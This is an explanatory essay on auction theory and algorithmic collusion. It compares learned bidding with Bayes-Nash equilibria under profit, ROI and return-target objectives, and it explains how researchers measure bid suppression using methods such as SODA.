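# Whether Learning Bidders Collude in Auctions, and How Collusion Is Measured Against Equilibrium

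## What does it mean for bidding algorithms to collude?

An auction collects bids for an item and applies a fixed rule to decide who gets it and at what price. Software now does much of the bidding. When a web page loads, for example, an exchange auctions its advertising space within milliseconds, and programs bid for the advertisers. Many of these programs learn how much to bid from the results of earlier auctions, and they bid against one another repeatedly. Several of them, each learning on its own, could settle on bids well below what competition would produce. The seller would then earn roughly as much as in a rigged auction, even though the bidders had made no agreement.

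*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) provides the best-known evidence for this worry. In its simulations, two bidders who valued the item equally used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. Revenue could be significantly lower when the winner paid their own bid than when the winner paid the runner-up's. Large advertising exchanges, including Google's, had recently switched from the second payment rule to the first. Whether such low revenue amounts to collusion depends on what competing bidders would have bid, which depends on the auction's rules and what the bidders want.

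### The auction and the bidders' aims

Several bidders submit sealed bids for a single item. Each bidder has a private value, which is what the item is worth to them and is known only to them. This value is drawn from a probability distribution, for instance one where every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The highest bidder wins, and the payment rule sets the price. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, and in a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid.

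Suppose the bids are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The winner pays 0.8 in a first-price auction and 0.5 in a second-price auction. Sellers often add a reserve price, the lowest bid that can win. A reserve of 0.6 leaves the first-price payment at 0.8 but raises the second-price payment to 0.6, because the second-price winner pays the higher of the reserve and the second-highest bid. A reserve of 0.9 is above every bid, so nobody buys.

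The comparison favors the first-price rule because it holds the bids fixed, while bidders adjust their bids to the rule they face. In a second-price auction, a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what they pay, so bidding one's true value is optimal whatever the others do. If the highest rival bid is 0.5, a bidder with value 0.8 pays 0.5 with any winning bid and gains nothing by bidding below 0.8. In a first-price auction, the same bidder would pay 0.8 by bidding 0.8 and make no profit, so they have to bid less than the item is worth to them, by an amount that depends on their aim.

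Auction theory usually assumes quasilinear utility, also called payoff or profit, which is value minus price if the bidder wins and zero otherwise. Advertisers often care about return on investment (ROI) instead. ROI utility is profit divided by price if the bidder wins and zero otherwise. The two utilities can rank the same purchases in opposite orders.

| Purchase | Quasilinear utility | ROI utility |
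|---|---|---|
| Value 1 at price 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value 0.3 at price 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |

A profit maximiser prefers the purchase at 0.5, while an ROI maximiser prefers the one at 0.1, whose profit is twice its price. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2026), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, trace the ROI objective to delegation. An advertiser gives a budget to a specialised bidding firm, does not want any of it back, and judges the firm by the value it gets per unit of money spent. A reserve price matters more under this objective because ROI grows without bound as the price nears zero. With values of at most 1 and a reserve of 0.05, ROI utility cannot exceed 19.

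### Best response, equilibrium and revenue equivalence

A bidding strategy assigns a bid to every value a bidder might have. A best response is the strategy that gives a bidder the highest expected utility against the others' strategies. Levin's *Notes on the Revenue Equivalence Theorem* gives an example with two profit-maximising bidders in a first-price auction, each with a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the rival always bids half their value. The rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of *b* in that range wins with probability 2*b*. A bidder with value 0.8 therefore expects a profit of 2*b*(0.8 − *b*), which is 0.30 at a bid of 0.3, 0.32 at 0.4 and 0.30 at 0.5. The best bid is 0.4, half the bidder's value, and the same calculation shows that bidding half is best for every other value.

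Each bidder's strategy is therefore a best response to the other's, so the pair is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, meaning that no bidder can raise their expected utility by changing only their own strategy. Let βᵢ be bidder *i*'s strategy, β₋ᵢ everyone else's, and uᵢ bidder *i*'s expected utility. In equilibrium, uᵢ(βᵢ, β₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(β′ᵢ, β₋ᵢ) for every bidder *i* and every alternative strategy β′ᵢ. "Bayes" refers to averaging over rivals' values, which the bidder cannot see.

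The equilibrium depends on what bidders maximize. Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 maximizes expected ROI instead of expected profit, while the rival still bids half their value and the reserve is 0.05. The expected ROI of a bid *b* is 2*b*(0.8 − *b*)/*b*, or 1.6 − 2*b*, which falls as the bid rises, so the bidder's best response drops from 0.4 to the reserve without any coordination. A bid of 0.05 wins one auction in ten at a return of 15, for an expected ROI of 1.5, compared with 0.8 from bidding 0.4.

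For profit maximisers the payment rule turns out not to matter to the seller on average, a result known as revenue equivalence. Border (2017), in *Brief notes on Revenue Equivalence*, lists what it needs:

- The bidders' values are independent draws from one continuous distribution.
- The bidders are risk-neutral and have quasilinear utility.
- They play an equilibrium in which the item, if it sells, goes to the bidder with the highest value.
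- Both auctions shut out the same low values, which a common reserve price ensures, and a bidder at the cutoff expects zero profit.

Expected revenue then depends on the number of bidders, the distribution and the cutoff, and the payment rule drops out of the formula altogether.

Levin's argument for why this holds considers a bidder who has already bid and then learns that the item is worth slightly more to them than they thought. They gain the extra amount if they win and nothing if they lose, and adjusting the bid would add only a negligible further gain. Expected profit therefore rises with value at a rate equal to the probability of winning, which is the same under any rule that gives the item to the bidder with the highest value. With two bidders and evenly spread values, each bidder's profit averages 1/6. The winner values the item at 2/3 on average, which leaves an average of 1/3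 for the seller under either rule.

Revenue still differs between the two formats in single auctions. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, the second-price auction brings in 0.5 and the first-price auction 0.4. If the values are 0.8 and 0.2, the second-price auction brings in 0.2 and the first-price auction still brings in 0.4. But a persistent gap in average revenue means that at least one of the conditions has failed. Collusion and bad learning both break the requirement that bidders play the equilibrium of the single auction, and ROI bidders break the requirement of quasilinear utility.

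### Learning from wins and losses

To compute an equilibrium bid, a bidding program needs to know the distribution of its rivals' values, but it rarely does. A common design instead restricts bids to a grid, such as multiples of 0.05, and keeps a running score for each bid. In every auction, the program picks a bid, observes what it earned, and updates the score. How much it learns depends on the feedback it gets. *No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* (2025) distinguishes full feedback, where the bidder sees the highest competing bid after each auction, from bandit feedback, where the bidder sees only whether they won. Under bandit feedback, a bidder who wins at 0.40 can't tell whether 0.25 would also have won.

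The program therefore has to explore, sometimes choosing bids that currently look inferior to find out what they earn. The simplest method picks a random bid with some small probability and otherwise the bid with the best score. Too much exploration wastes money on bad bids, while too little can leave mistakes uncorrected. For example, a program that tries 0.45 once and loses because a rival happens to have a high value may never try 0.45 again.

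*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a more careful method, a variant of an algorithm called Exp3. It chooses bids at random, favouring those that have done well but keeping every bid's probability above a minimum. To correct for trying some bids less often than others, it divides each reward by the probability of having chosen that bid. If a bid has a one-in-ten chance of selection and earns 0.3, the program records 3 for it when it is chosen and 0 otherwise, so the records average out to 0.3. Q-learning, the algorithm in most collusion experiments, simply moves the score of the chosen bid part of the way towards each new reward. Some versions keep separate scores for different recent histories. Q-learning's guarantees assume a stable environment, but a rival that is also learning makes the environment unstable.

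Hartline defines a learner's regret as the total that the best single bid would have earned in hindsight, minus what the learner earned, divided by the number of rounds. For example, suppose a bidder with value 0.8 wins ties and enters three first-price auctions where the highest competing bids are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. Bids of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 earn 0.4, 0 and 0.3, for a total of 0.7. A constant bid of 0.3 would have won the first and third auctions and earned 1.0, and no other constant bid would have earned more. The regret is (1.0 − 0.7)/3 = 0.1 per auction. A no-regret learner's regret shrinks to zero as the number of auctions grows.

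Low bids can leave bidders with high regret. If two bidders, both with value 0.8, always bid 0.05 and split the wins evenly, each earns an average of 0.375 per auction. Either could have bid 0.10, won every time and earned 0.70, so each has a regret of 0.325 and neither can be a no-regret learner while this lasts. But regret is calculated with the rival's bids held fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the rival would have responded with a higher bid, which is central to most accounts of collusion.

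### Cartels, tacit collusion and algorithms

An explicit cartel rests on an agreement. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports current cases: a guilty plea in the United States over bid rigging in the bovine artificial insemination industry, and penalties in Japan for dozens of companies that rigged bids on condominium repairs. (The repair companies were bidding to sell their work, so their cartel pushed prices up. A cartel of buyers pushes them down.)

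Tacit collusion needs no agreement. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) uses the OECD's definition, in which competitors sustain tacit collusion "by recognizing their mutual interdependence". Each decides alone but knows that an aggressive move now will bring a response later. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain many outcomes that would not be equilibria of a single game. Low bids might therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game, so researchers on algorithmic collusion use the equilibrium of the single game as their baseline.

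Algorithmic collusion, in the same account, is a form of tacit collusion in which learning algorithms reach such outcomes although nobody programmed them to. This is a problem for regulators because many jurisdictions outlaw only explicit agreements, according to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), and Hartline adds that a search of the source code would reveal no intent to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) disputes that the collusion is tacit, arguing that the effect appears only when designers coordinate their algorithms' parameters, which would make it explicit collusion among the designers.

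Researchers also disagree about whether colluding algorithms learn to punish deviations. The evidence comes from pricing, where algorithms act as sellers and collusion means high prices. Calvano and colleagues (2020) forced one Q-learning seller to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back, which they interpreted as a learned scheme of reward and punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the pattern in 1,024 pairs of sellers but questioned that interpretation. A forced price *increase* set off the same price drop in 960 of the pairs. The one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible deviation, calculated exactly against each rival with its strategy held fixed, raised profit by 17.5% on average. Prices stayed high because the algorithms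 never tried that deviation.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a different learning method and found a different result. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. In the rest, the gain from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a percent. The Q-learning pairs show that algorithms can pass the one-period test and still fail the longer one, so the 36% may overstate how often deterrence holds. Still, some algorithms seem to learn something close to deterrence.

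Nearly all of the published cases are collusion if the term covers any price away from the competitive level, but many are not if it requires deterrence. Hartline defines competitive behaviour instead, partly because outsiders cannot tell whether a seller posts a high price as a strategy or out of ignorance. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) uses the neutral term "bid suppression" for the low first-price bids that Banchio and Skrzypacz found. The term means bids below the equilibrium of the single auction, whatever the cause, so an observer who knows that equilibrium can establish bid suppression without explaining the low bids.

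### Three explanations of a low price

Collusion is the explanation that interests regulators. Colluding bidders keep their bids low even though each could win more by bidding higher. On the stricter definition, each bidder does this because rivals would respond to a higher bid and wipe out the gain.

Failed learning can produce the same bids without any such threat. Hartline separates experiments where algorithms can react to past play, and learn tit-for-tat, from those where they cannot and prices are still uncompetitive. In the latter, the algorithm treats its rewards as independent draws from a fixed source, although they depend on what its rivals are learning. A better bid exists, but the algorithm has misestimated its reward or stopped trying it.

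The remaining possibility is an ordinary equilibrium among bidders who want something other than profit. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner show that ROI maximisers earn the seller less in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction even when every bidder plays a best response. Their bids match the equilibrium for ROI maximisers but look suppressed when compared with the equilibrium for profit maximisers. Low first-price revenue is therefore "not uniquely diagnostic of collusion", they write, but they are also clear that their benchmark does not make collusion unlikely in real advertising markets.

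## What would bidders bid if they did not collude?

Measuring bid suppression starts with working out the equilibrium of a single auction. Profit maximisers and ROI maximisers bid the same in second-price auctions but differently in first-price auctions. For example, in a first-price auction with two bidders and a reserve price of 0.05, a bidder who values the item at 1 bids 0.501 to maximise profit and 0.250 to maximise ROI.

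The ROI benchmark and the setting for the derivations below come from *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*. N bidders each draw a value independently from the same continuous distribution, and F(v) is the probability that a value falls below v. A reserve price r above zero keeps the ROI ratio finite.

### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, truthful bidding is the best strategy for both a profit maximiser and an ROI maximiser. Let p be the higher of the reserve and the highest rival bid. The winner pays p whatever they bid, so their ROI is (v − p)/p, which is positive when p is below v and negative when p is above it. An ROI maximiser therefore wants to win exactly when p is below v, and bidding v achieves this for every p.

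A bidder with value 0.8 whose strongest rival bids 0.5 wins with any bid above 0.5 and earns an ROI of 0.6. A bid of 0.45 would lose. Bidding 0.9 instead of 0.8 changes the outcome only when the strongest rival's bid p lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and then the bidder overpays. Winning at 0.85, for example, gives an ROI of −0.06.

In a second-price auction, bidders do best to bid their value as long as winning helps them when the price is below that value and hurts them when it is above. This is true whether they maximize profit or ROI, because the two goals weight good purchases differently but the same purchases are good under both. The seller's revenue is therefore the same in either case. With N bidders, a reserve price r, and values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, expected revenue is (N − 1)/(N + 1) + r^N − 2N·r^(N+1)/(N + 1). At a reserve of 0.05, this is 0.336 with two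 bidders and 0.500 with three.

### First-price auctions

Suppose every rival uses the same strategy β, which assigns higher bids to higher values. A bidder with value v can think of any bid as the one that somebody with value x would make, β(x). It wins if all N − 1 rivals have values below x, which happens with probability G(x) = F(x)^(N−1). The bidder's expected utility is then:

- for a profit maximiser, G(x)·(v − β(x));
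- for an ROI maximiser, G(x)·(v/β(x) − 1).

The strategy β is an equilibrium if, for every value v, the best x to imitate is v itself. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero at x = v gives a differential equation for each objective:

- profit: β′(v) = [G′(v)/G(v)]·(v − β(v));
- ROI: β′(v) = [G′(v)/G(v)]·(v − β(v))·β(v)/v.

The two differ only in the factor β(v)/v, the bid as a share of the value. Both start from β(r) = r, because a bidder whose value equals the reserve can win without a loss only by bidding the reserve.

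The profit equation is easy to solve because it says that G(v)·β(v) changes at the rate v·G′(v), which does not involve β. The ROI equation contains β squared, and Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, who call it "hard to solve analytically" in general, give a formula only for evenly spread values. It becomes just as easy when written in terms of 1/β, since G(v)/β(v) changes at the rate G′(v)/v. Integrating both from r upwards gives:

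- profit: G(v)·β(v) = r·G(r) + ∫ y·G′(y) dy;
- ROI: G(v)/β(v) = G(r)/r + ∫ (1/y)·G′(y) dy,

with both integrals running from r to v.

These formulas can be read as averages. Let Y be the highest value among the rivals, so that G is the distribution of Y, and replace Y by the reserve whenever Y is lower. The profit maximiser bids the average of this quantity, given that Y is below v. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026), a paper on auctions among blockchain traders, gives the same rule without a reserve, which is to bid the expected highest rival value, assuming that you have the highest value yourself. The ROI maximiser bids the harmonic average of the same quantity under the same condition, which is the reciprocal of the average of its reciprocals.

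Both solutions are equilibria. Raising the imitated value x changes the bidder's expected payoff at the rate G′(x)·(v − x) under the profit solution and G′(x)·(v − x)/x under the ROI solution. Both rates are positive when x is below v and negative when x is above v, so the bidder does best by bidding according to their own value.

### Why ROI bids are lower for any distribution

The harmonic mean of a set of positive numbers is below the ordinary mean unless the numbers are all equal. For example, the ordinary mean of 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.4, and their harmonic mean is 0.3. Above the reserve, the possible values of Y are never all equal, so an ROI maximiser bids less than a profit maximiser with the same value, whatever the distribution.

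Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner prove that ROI bids are lower than profit bids by comparing the slopes of the two bidding curves. Where both curves pass through the same bid b at the same value v, the slope of the ROI curve minus the slope of the profit curve is −[G′(v)/G(v)]·(v − b)²/v, which is negative whenever b is below v. The curves start together at the reserve, and the ROI curve immediately drops below the profit curve. It can't meet the profit curve again, because it would have to be at least as steep at that point. Their online appendix gives the difference a plus sign, which would put ROI bids above profit bids, but this is a sign error and the theorem is correct.

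An ROI maximiser has less reason to raise a bid than a profit maximiser, because a higher price both reduces profit and increases the amount that profit is divided by. Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 raises a bid from 0.40 to 0.41. The extra chance of winning is the same under either objective. Profit per win falls from 0.40 to 0.39, a loss of 2.5%, while ROI per win falls from 1 to 0.951, a loss of 4.9%.

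### Formulas for evenly spread values

When values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, F(v) = v and G(v) = v^(N−1), and the integrals have closed forms for every v from r to 1:

- profit, any N: β(v) = ((N − 1)/N)·v + r^N/(N·v^(N−1));
- ROI, N = 2: β(v) = v/(1 − ln r + ln v);
- ROI, N above 2: β(v) = (N − 2)·v^(N−1)/((N − 1)·v^(N−2) − r^(N−2)).

The ROI formula is different for two bidders because the integral of 1/y is a logarithm. At v = 1 and r = 0.05, it gives a bid of 1/(1 + 2.996) = 0.250 with two bidders and 1/(2 − 0.05) = 0.513 with three. The profit formula gives bids of 0.501 with two bidders and 0.667 with three.

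Lowering the reserve barely affects the bids of profit maximisers but greatly reduces those of two ROI maximisers. An ROI maximiser with value 1 bids 0.250 at a reserve of 0.05, 0.178 at 0.01 and 0.126 at 0.001, and the bid falls very slowly to zero as the reserve does. Without a reserve, two ROI bidders would bid next to nothing even if neither was colluding. Each faces a single rival who often has a tiny value, and possible wins at tiny prices dominate the average of reciprocals.

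With three or more bidders, the formula tends to ((N − 2)/(N − 1))·v as the reserve approaches zero, which is what a profit maximiser bids in an auction with N − 1 bidders. Three ROI maximisers bid half their values, as two profit maximisers would, and ten bid like nine profit maximisers. This happens because the harmonic mean is an average that weights each number in inverse proportion to its size. Among N − 1 rivals, the highest value lies near y with a likelihood proportional to y^(N−2). Dividing by y turns this into y^(N−3), the likelihood with one fewer rival.

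These formulas assume that bidders can choose any bid. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner's learning simulations restrict bids to multiples of 0.05. On that grid, two ROI bidders have an equilibrium in which both bid the reserve at every value, so the simulations use three bidders instead. If a rival always bids 0.05 and ties split evenly, matching that bid earns a bidder with value v an expected ROI of 10v − 0.5. The next bid up, 0.10, wins every time but earns only 10v − 1. On a continuous scale, the bidder could bid 0.051 and almost double their return, but the grid doesn't allow that bid. Both bidding the reserve is therefore an ordinary equilibrium of the single auction, even though it looks like the most complete collusion possible.

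### What the seller loses

Bidders bid truthfully in a second-price auction whether they maximise profit or ROI, so revenue is the same in both cases. Profit maximisers generate that same revenue in a first-price auction, by revenue equivalence. ROI maximisers bid less than profit maximisers in a first-price auction, so they generate less revenue there than in a second-price auction. This holds for any distribution that meets the conditions above.

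The size of the gap depends mostly on the number of bidders. These figures follow from the formulas, for evenly spread values and a reserve of 0.05:

| Bidders | Profit maximiser's first-price bid at value 1 | ROI maximiser's first-price bid at value 1 | Second-price revenue | First-price revenue, ROI maximisers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.501 | 0.250 | 0.336 | 0.184 | −45% |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.388 | −22% |
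| 5 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.625 | −6% |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.889 | 0.818 | 0.808 | −1% |

As the reserve goes to zero, the loss becomes exactly 1/(N − 1)² of second-price revenue, which is all of it with two bidders, a quarter with three, and a ninth with four. An exchange with many active bidders for each advertising slot would lose little. But a particular slot can have far fewer bidders than the exchange has customers, because targeting rules and private deals exclude many of them.

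Raising the reserve price also increases revenue more with ROI bidders. With two of them, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 0.057 to first-price revenue, which starts at only 0.127. The same change adds 0.002 to second-price revenue.

For cases without a formula, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner computed equilibria numerically on a grid of 64 values and 64 bids. With two bidders, moving from the second-price to the first-price rule changed revenue as follows:

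| Bidders' objectives | Evenly spread values | Bell-shaped values |
|---|---|---|
| Profit and profit | +1% | −1% |
| ROI and ROI | −42% | −30% |
| ROI and profit | −30% | −19% |

The first row should be zero, so its value indicates the size of the numerical error. The second row shows 42%, while the exact formulas give 45%. The bell-shaped distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, cut off at 0 and 1. It produces fewer rivals with tiny values, which brings the harmonic mean closer to the arithmetic mean and narrows the gap.

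When one bidder maximises ROI and the other maximises profit, the seller loses most of the revenue it would lose if both maximised ROI. The ROI maximiser bids low, so the profit maximiser can lower its own bid in response. Because the two use different strategies, the profit maximiser sometimes wins even when the ROI maximiser values the item more.

### Is ROI in each auction the right objective?

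Everything above depends on what the bidder maximises, and "return on investment" (ROI) can mean several things. The model scores each auction and adds up the scores. An advertiser is more likely to compare total value with total spending across a campaign, which can lead to a different judgement. Suppose a bidder has bought an item worth 0.3 at a price of 0.1 and can also buy one worth 1 at a price of 0.5. The second purchase has an ROI of 1, so it raises the sum of the scores, but it lowers the campaign's ROI from 2 to 1.17.

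Some practitioners use return on spend, value divided by price, which is ROI plus one. Adding one doesn't change how past purchases rank, but it does change how a bidder ranks winning against losing, because a loser gets zero and a winner always gets something positive, even after paying far more than the item is worth. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner show that if bids have an upper limit and ties are broken at random, everybody bidding the limit is an equilibrium under either payment rule, because anyone who bids less never wins. Revenue then equals the limit in both auctions, so the gap between them disappears.

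They also computed equilibria for two bidders who put weight λ on return on spend and 1 − λ on ROI. The first-price shortfall was 42% at λ = 0, 45% at λ = 0.25, 44% at λ = 0.5, 29% at λ = 0.75 and zero at λ = 1. A win at price p is worth v/p − (1 − λ), which is positive for any price below v/(1 − λ), so the bidder acts like an ROI maximiser whose values are all larger by the factor 1/(1 − λ). As λ rises, these values grow relative to the reserve, which widens the gap until second-price bids start hitting the upper limit and second-price revenue stops growing.

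Because nobody can bid without limit, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner also gave return-on-spend bidders a budget for each auction. Their utility from winning is v/p + ln(B − p), with the budget B set at 1.01, so the logarithm heavily penalises prices near the budget. A bidder with value 0.5 then gains from winning at any price up to about 0.58, and one with value 1 only up to about 0.75, so truthful bidding is no longer optimal in the second-price auction. The first-price auction still raised less revenue than the second-price auction, but the loss was 6% for evenly spread values and 3% for bell-shaped ones, compared with 26% and 15% for ROI maximisers. The first-price auction's disadvantage therefore remains when bidders have budgets, but its size depends heavily on the pure ROI objective.

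The literature on automated bidding mostly uses another model, in which the bidder maximises the total value won, subject to a minimum return on spending. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, states the condition as total value across all auctions being at least τ times total spending, where τ is the advertiser's target. Individual purchases can miss the target if others make up for them.

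*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives a second-price example with a target of 1, so the advertiser must break even. Bidding one's value wins two items worth 8 in total for a total price of 7. Bidding 7/6 of one's value also wins a third item, worth 7 at a price of 8. Total value and total spending are then both 15, so the bidder still breaks even and wins nearly twice as much value. A profit maximiser would refuse the third item, and so would an ROI maximiser, because it costs more than it is worth. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) makes the general point that in a second-price auction, bidding one's value always maximises profit but is typically not the best way to maximise value under a return constraint.

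The equilibrium for such bidders follows from the profit-maximising case. Jiang and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee of Anonymous Pricing for Mixed Bidders*, attach a multiplier λ to the break-even condition, so the bidder maximises V + λ(V − P), where V is the expected value won and P is the expected payment. Dividing by λ gives μV − P, where μ = 1 + 1/λ. The bidder therefore behaves like a profit maximiser whose values are all multiplied by μ, with μ set so that the bidder exactly breaks even.

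For two bidders with evenly spread values and a negligible reserve, the winner's value averages 2/3 and the price averages μ/3 under either payment rule, so breaking even requires μ = 2. Both bidders bid twice their value in the second-price auction and half that amount, their actual value, in the first-price auction. The seller collects 2/3 on average in both auctions, which is the winner's full value. Revenue is again equal under the two rules, but higher, because both rules give the item to the bidder with the highest value and the break-even condition then fixes the total payment.

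The table compares the objectives for two bidders, evenly spread values and a reserve of 0.05.

| Objective | First-price bid at value 0.8 | Second-price bid at value 0.8 | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| ROI in each auction | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Return on spend in each auction | upper limit | upper limit | upper limit | upper limit |
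| Total value, breaking even overall | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An ROI objective and a return target thus move first-price bids in opposite directions from the profit benchmark. A more demanding target lowers the figures in the last row, since a target of τ has the same effect as dividing every value by τ. At a target of 2, the bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.40 in the first-price auction, the same as a profit maximiser. At a target of 4 the bid is 0.20, about what an ROI maximiser would bid. Second-price revenue still distinguishes the target from the ROI objective, because a target of 2 halves it and a target of 4 quarters it, while ROI maximisation does not change it. An analyst who sees only first-price bids cannot make this comparison.

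With a reserve, break-even bidders can still bid more than profit maximisers, but the auction can earn less than a posted price. Jiang and Skoulakis work through a first-price auction between two break-even bidders with values spread evenly between 5/8 and 1 and a reserve of 5/6. These bidders enter with values as low as 0.731, even though they must pay at least 0.833, and a bidder with value 1 bids 0.943. Under the formulas derived earlier, a profit maximiser with value 1 would bid 0.870 and an ROI maximiser 0.867, and neither would enter with a value below the reserve. The seller earns 0.820 from the break-even bidders, compared with 0.587 from profit maximisers, but would earn 0.823 by posting a price of 5/6. Competing bidders use up the slack in their break-even condition outbidding each other, so they have less left for buying items worth less than the price. With profit maximisers,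 an auction with a reserve never earns less than a posted price at the same level, so this is another case of disappointing first-price revenue without collusion.

In practice, bidders often simplify by multiplying all their values by one common factor. According to *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (2021), if first-price bidders with a return constraint and no budget must bid this way, the best factor is 1 and the seller earns the highest possible revenue. That matches the first-price bid in the last row of the table. In one of the paper's examples, though, a bidder does better by varying the factor, and Aggarwal and colleagues note that the best first-price bid is generally a non-linear function of value. Bidding full value is therefore a benchmark for bidders who use a common factor. Using it for other bidders could make normal shading look like suppression.

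The argument for the ROI objective was that an advertiser gives a bidding firm a fixed budget and does not want any of it back. Taken literally, this means maximising total value subject to a limit on total spending. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner suggest that ROI maximisation can be understood as what remains of that problem once a shadow price on spending replaces the budget. But a shadow price λ makes the objective value minus λ times price, not a ratio. Maximising it is the same as maximising ordinary profit with every value divided by λ. And if all budgets run out under both payment rules, the seller collects the sum of the budgets either way, so there is no revenue gap between the rules.

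They acknowledge part of this. Their ROI maximiser has no reason to use up a budget and may pass over items with a low return, and they treat the ratio as a measure of efficiency in each auction, separate from any pacing system that spreads spending over time. That leaves the model in some tension with its motivation. At a reserve of 0.05, two ROI maximisers together pay 0.184 per auction for items worth 0.667 to the winner. An advertiser who did not want unspent money back would presumably tell the firm to bid more.

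When bidders have both budgets and return targets, either can cause low bids. *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (Liu, Shen and Wang, 2026) studies bidders who have both limits and take prices as given, and shows that the market-clearing outcome is unique under mild assumptions. This outcome can be implemented as a first-price auction in which each bidder bids their values multiplied by a single factor. A bidder with a tight budget uses a smaller factor, so their low bids reflect the budget.

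The best model depends on who does the bidding. Aggarwal and colleagues describe commercial products in which advertisers set a target cost per sale or a target return and software places the bids. They also cite evidence that some buyers in online advertising behave as if they face a return constraint. Paes Leme and colleagues think such targets are popular partly because advertisers can check them from total spending and total sales, whereas checking that a program maximised profit would require knowing what every other bid would have earned. They add that returns are easy to compare across channels such as television and print. These reasons all concern totals, so they favour the constraint over the per-auction ratio. Bidding firms that advertisers compare by ROI may be better described by the ratio model, but Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner concede that bidders' objectives are not directly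 observable and that real platforms may combine several.

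## How is a learned bidding profile compared with the equilibrium?

To find out whether simulated bidding programs suppressed their bids, a researcher turns the record of their values and bids into strategies, computes an equilibrium of the same auction and measures how far the strategies are from it. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* follows this procedure with simulated bidders, whose values and objectives the researcher chooses and therefore knows.

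The two most useful measurements are the seller's revenue and the relative utility loss, which is the share of best-response utility that a bidder gives up by playing the learned strategy. Either one can mislead on its own. If three profit maximisers all bid 10% below equilibrium, the seller loses 10% of its revenue, but each bidder gives up only 2.4% of the profit it could have made.

### Putting the auction on a grid

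A strategy over continuous values is a curve, and a learning program cannot keep a score for every point on it. The usual solution is a discretised game, which restricts values and bids to a finite grid. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner compute equilibria on a 64-point grid and use a coarser one for their learning programs, with 21 points from 0 to 1 for both values and bids.

Bids often tie on a grid, though they almost never do on a continuous scale, so the discretised game also needs a rule for ties. This rule can change the equilibrium. One option is to pick a winner at random among the highest bidders. Another is that nobody wins, which Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner chose for the 64-point grid because the computation worked better.

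### Computing the benchmark

The formulas derived earlier give the equilibrium of the continuous auction for identical bidders with evenly spread values, but they do not cover the discretised game, and most other settings have no formula. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2022), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, introduced a numerical method for such cases, simultaneous online dual averaging (SODA).

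SODA represents a strategy as a matrix with one row per value and one column per bid. Each entry is the probability that the bidder has that value and makes that bid, so each row sums to the probability of its value. The strategy can be random and can take any shape.

A small first-price auction illustrates the method. Two profit maximisers each value the item at 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. They can bid 0, 0.25 or 0.5, and a coin toss settles ties. Both start by choosing bids uniformly at random, so all six entries of each matrix are 1/6. Against such a rival, a bid of 0 wins with probability 1/6, a bid of 0.25 with probability 1/2 and a bid of 0.5 with probability 5/6. Multiplying each probability by the profit from winning gives the expected profits in the table.

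| | Bid 0 | Bid 0.25 | Bid 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 0.5: expected profit | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Value 0.5: probability after one step | 0.170 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Value 1: expected profit | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| Value 1: probability after one step | 0.120 | 0.182 | 0.198 |

A bidder's total expected profit is the sum of its matrix entries, each multiplied by the expected profit in the same position. The total is therefore linear in the bidder's own strategy, and the expected profits form its gradient, which gives the rate at which the total rises as probability moves to each entry. SODA takes a step in that direction. In one version, it multiplies each probability by e^(η × expected profit), where η is the step size (2 in the table), and then rescales each row to its original total. Both bidders update at the same time, SODA recalculates the expected profits against the new strategies,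 and the process repeats. In this example, the bidders settle on bidding half their value, 0.25 with value 0.5 and 0.5 with value 1, as in the continuous auction.

The gradient also gives the best response. Bichler and colleagues write it as a linear program, but each value can be solved separately by putting all its probability on the bid with the highest expected utility. The same calculation works for ROI maximisers, with expected ROI in place of expected profit.

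This procedure does not describe how real bidders learn, because calculating the gradient requires every rival's complete strategy and a bidding program has access only to its own results. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner use SODA only as a baseline.

### Why a limit point is an equilibrium

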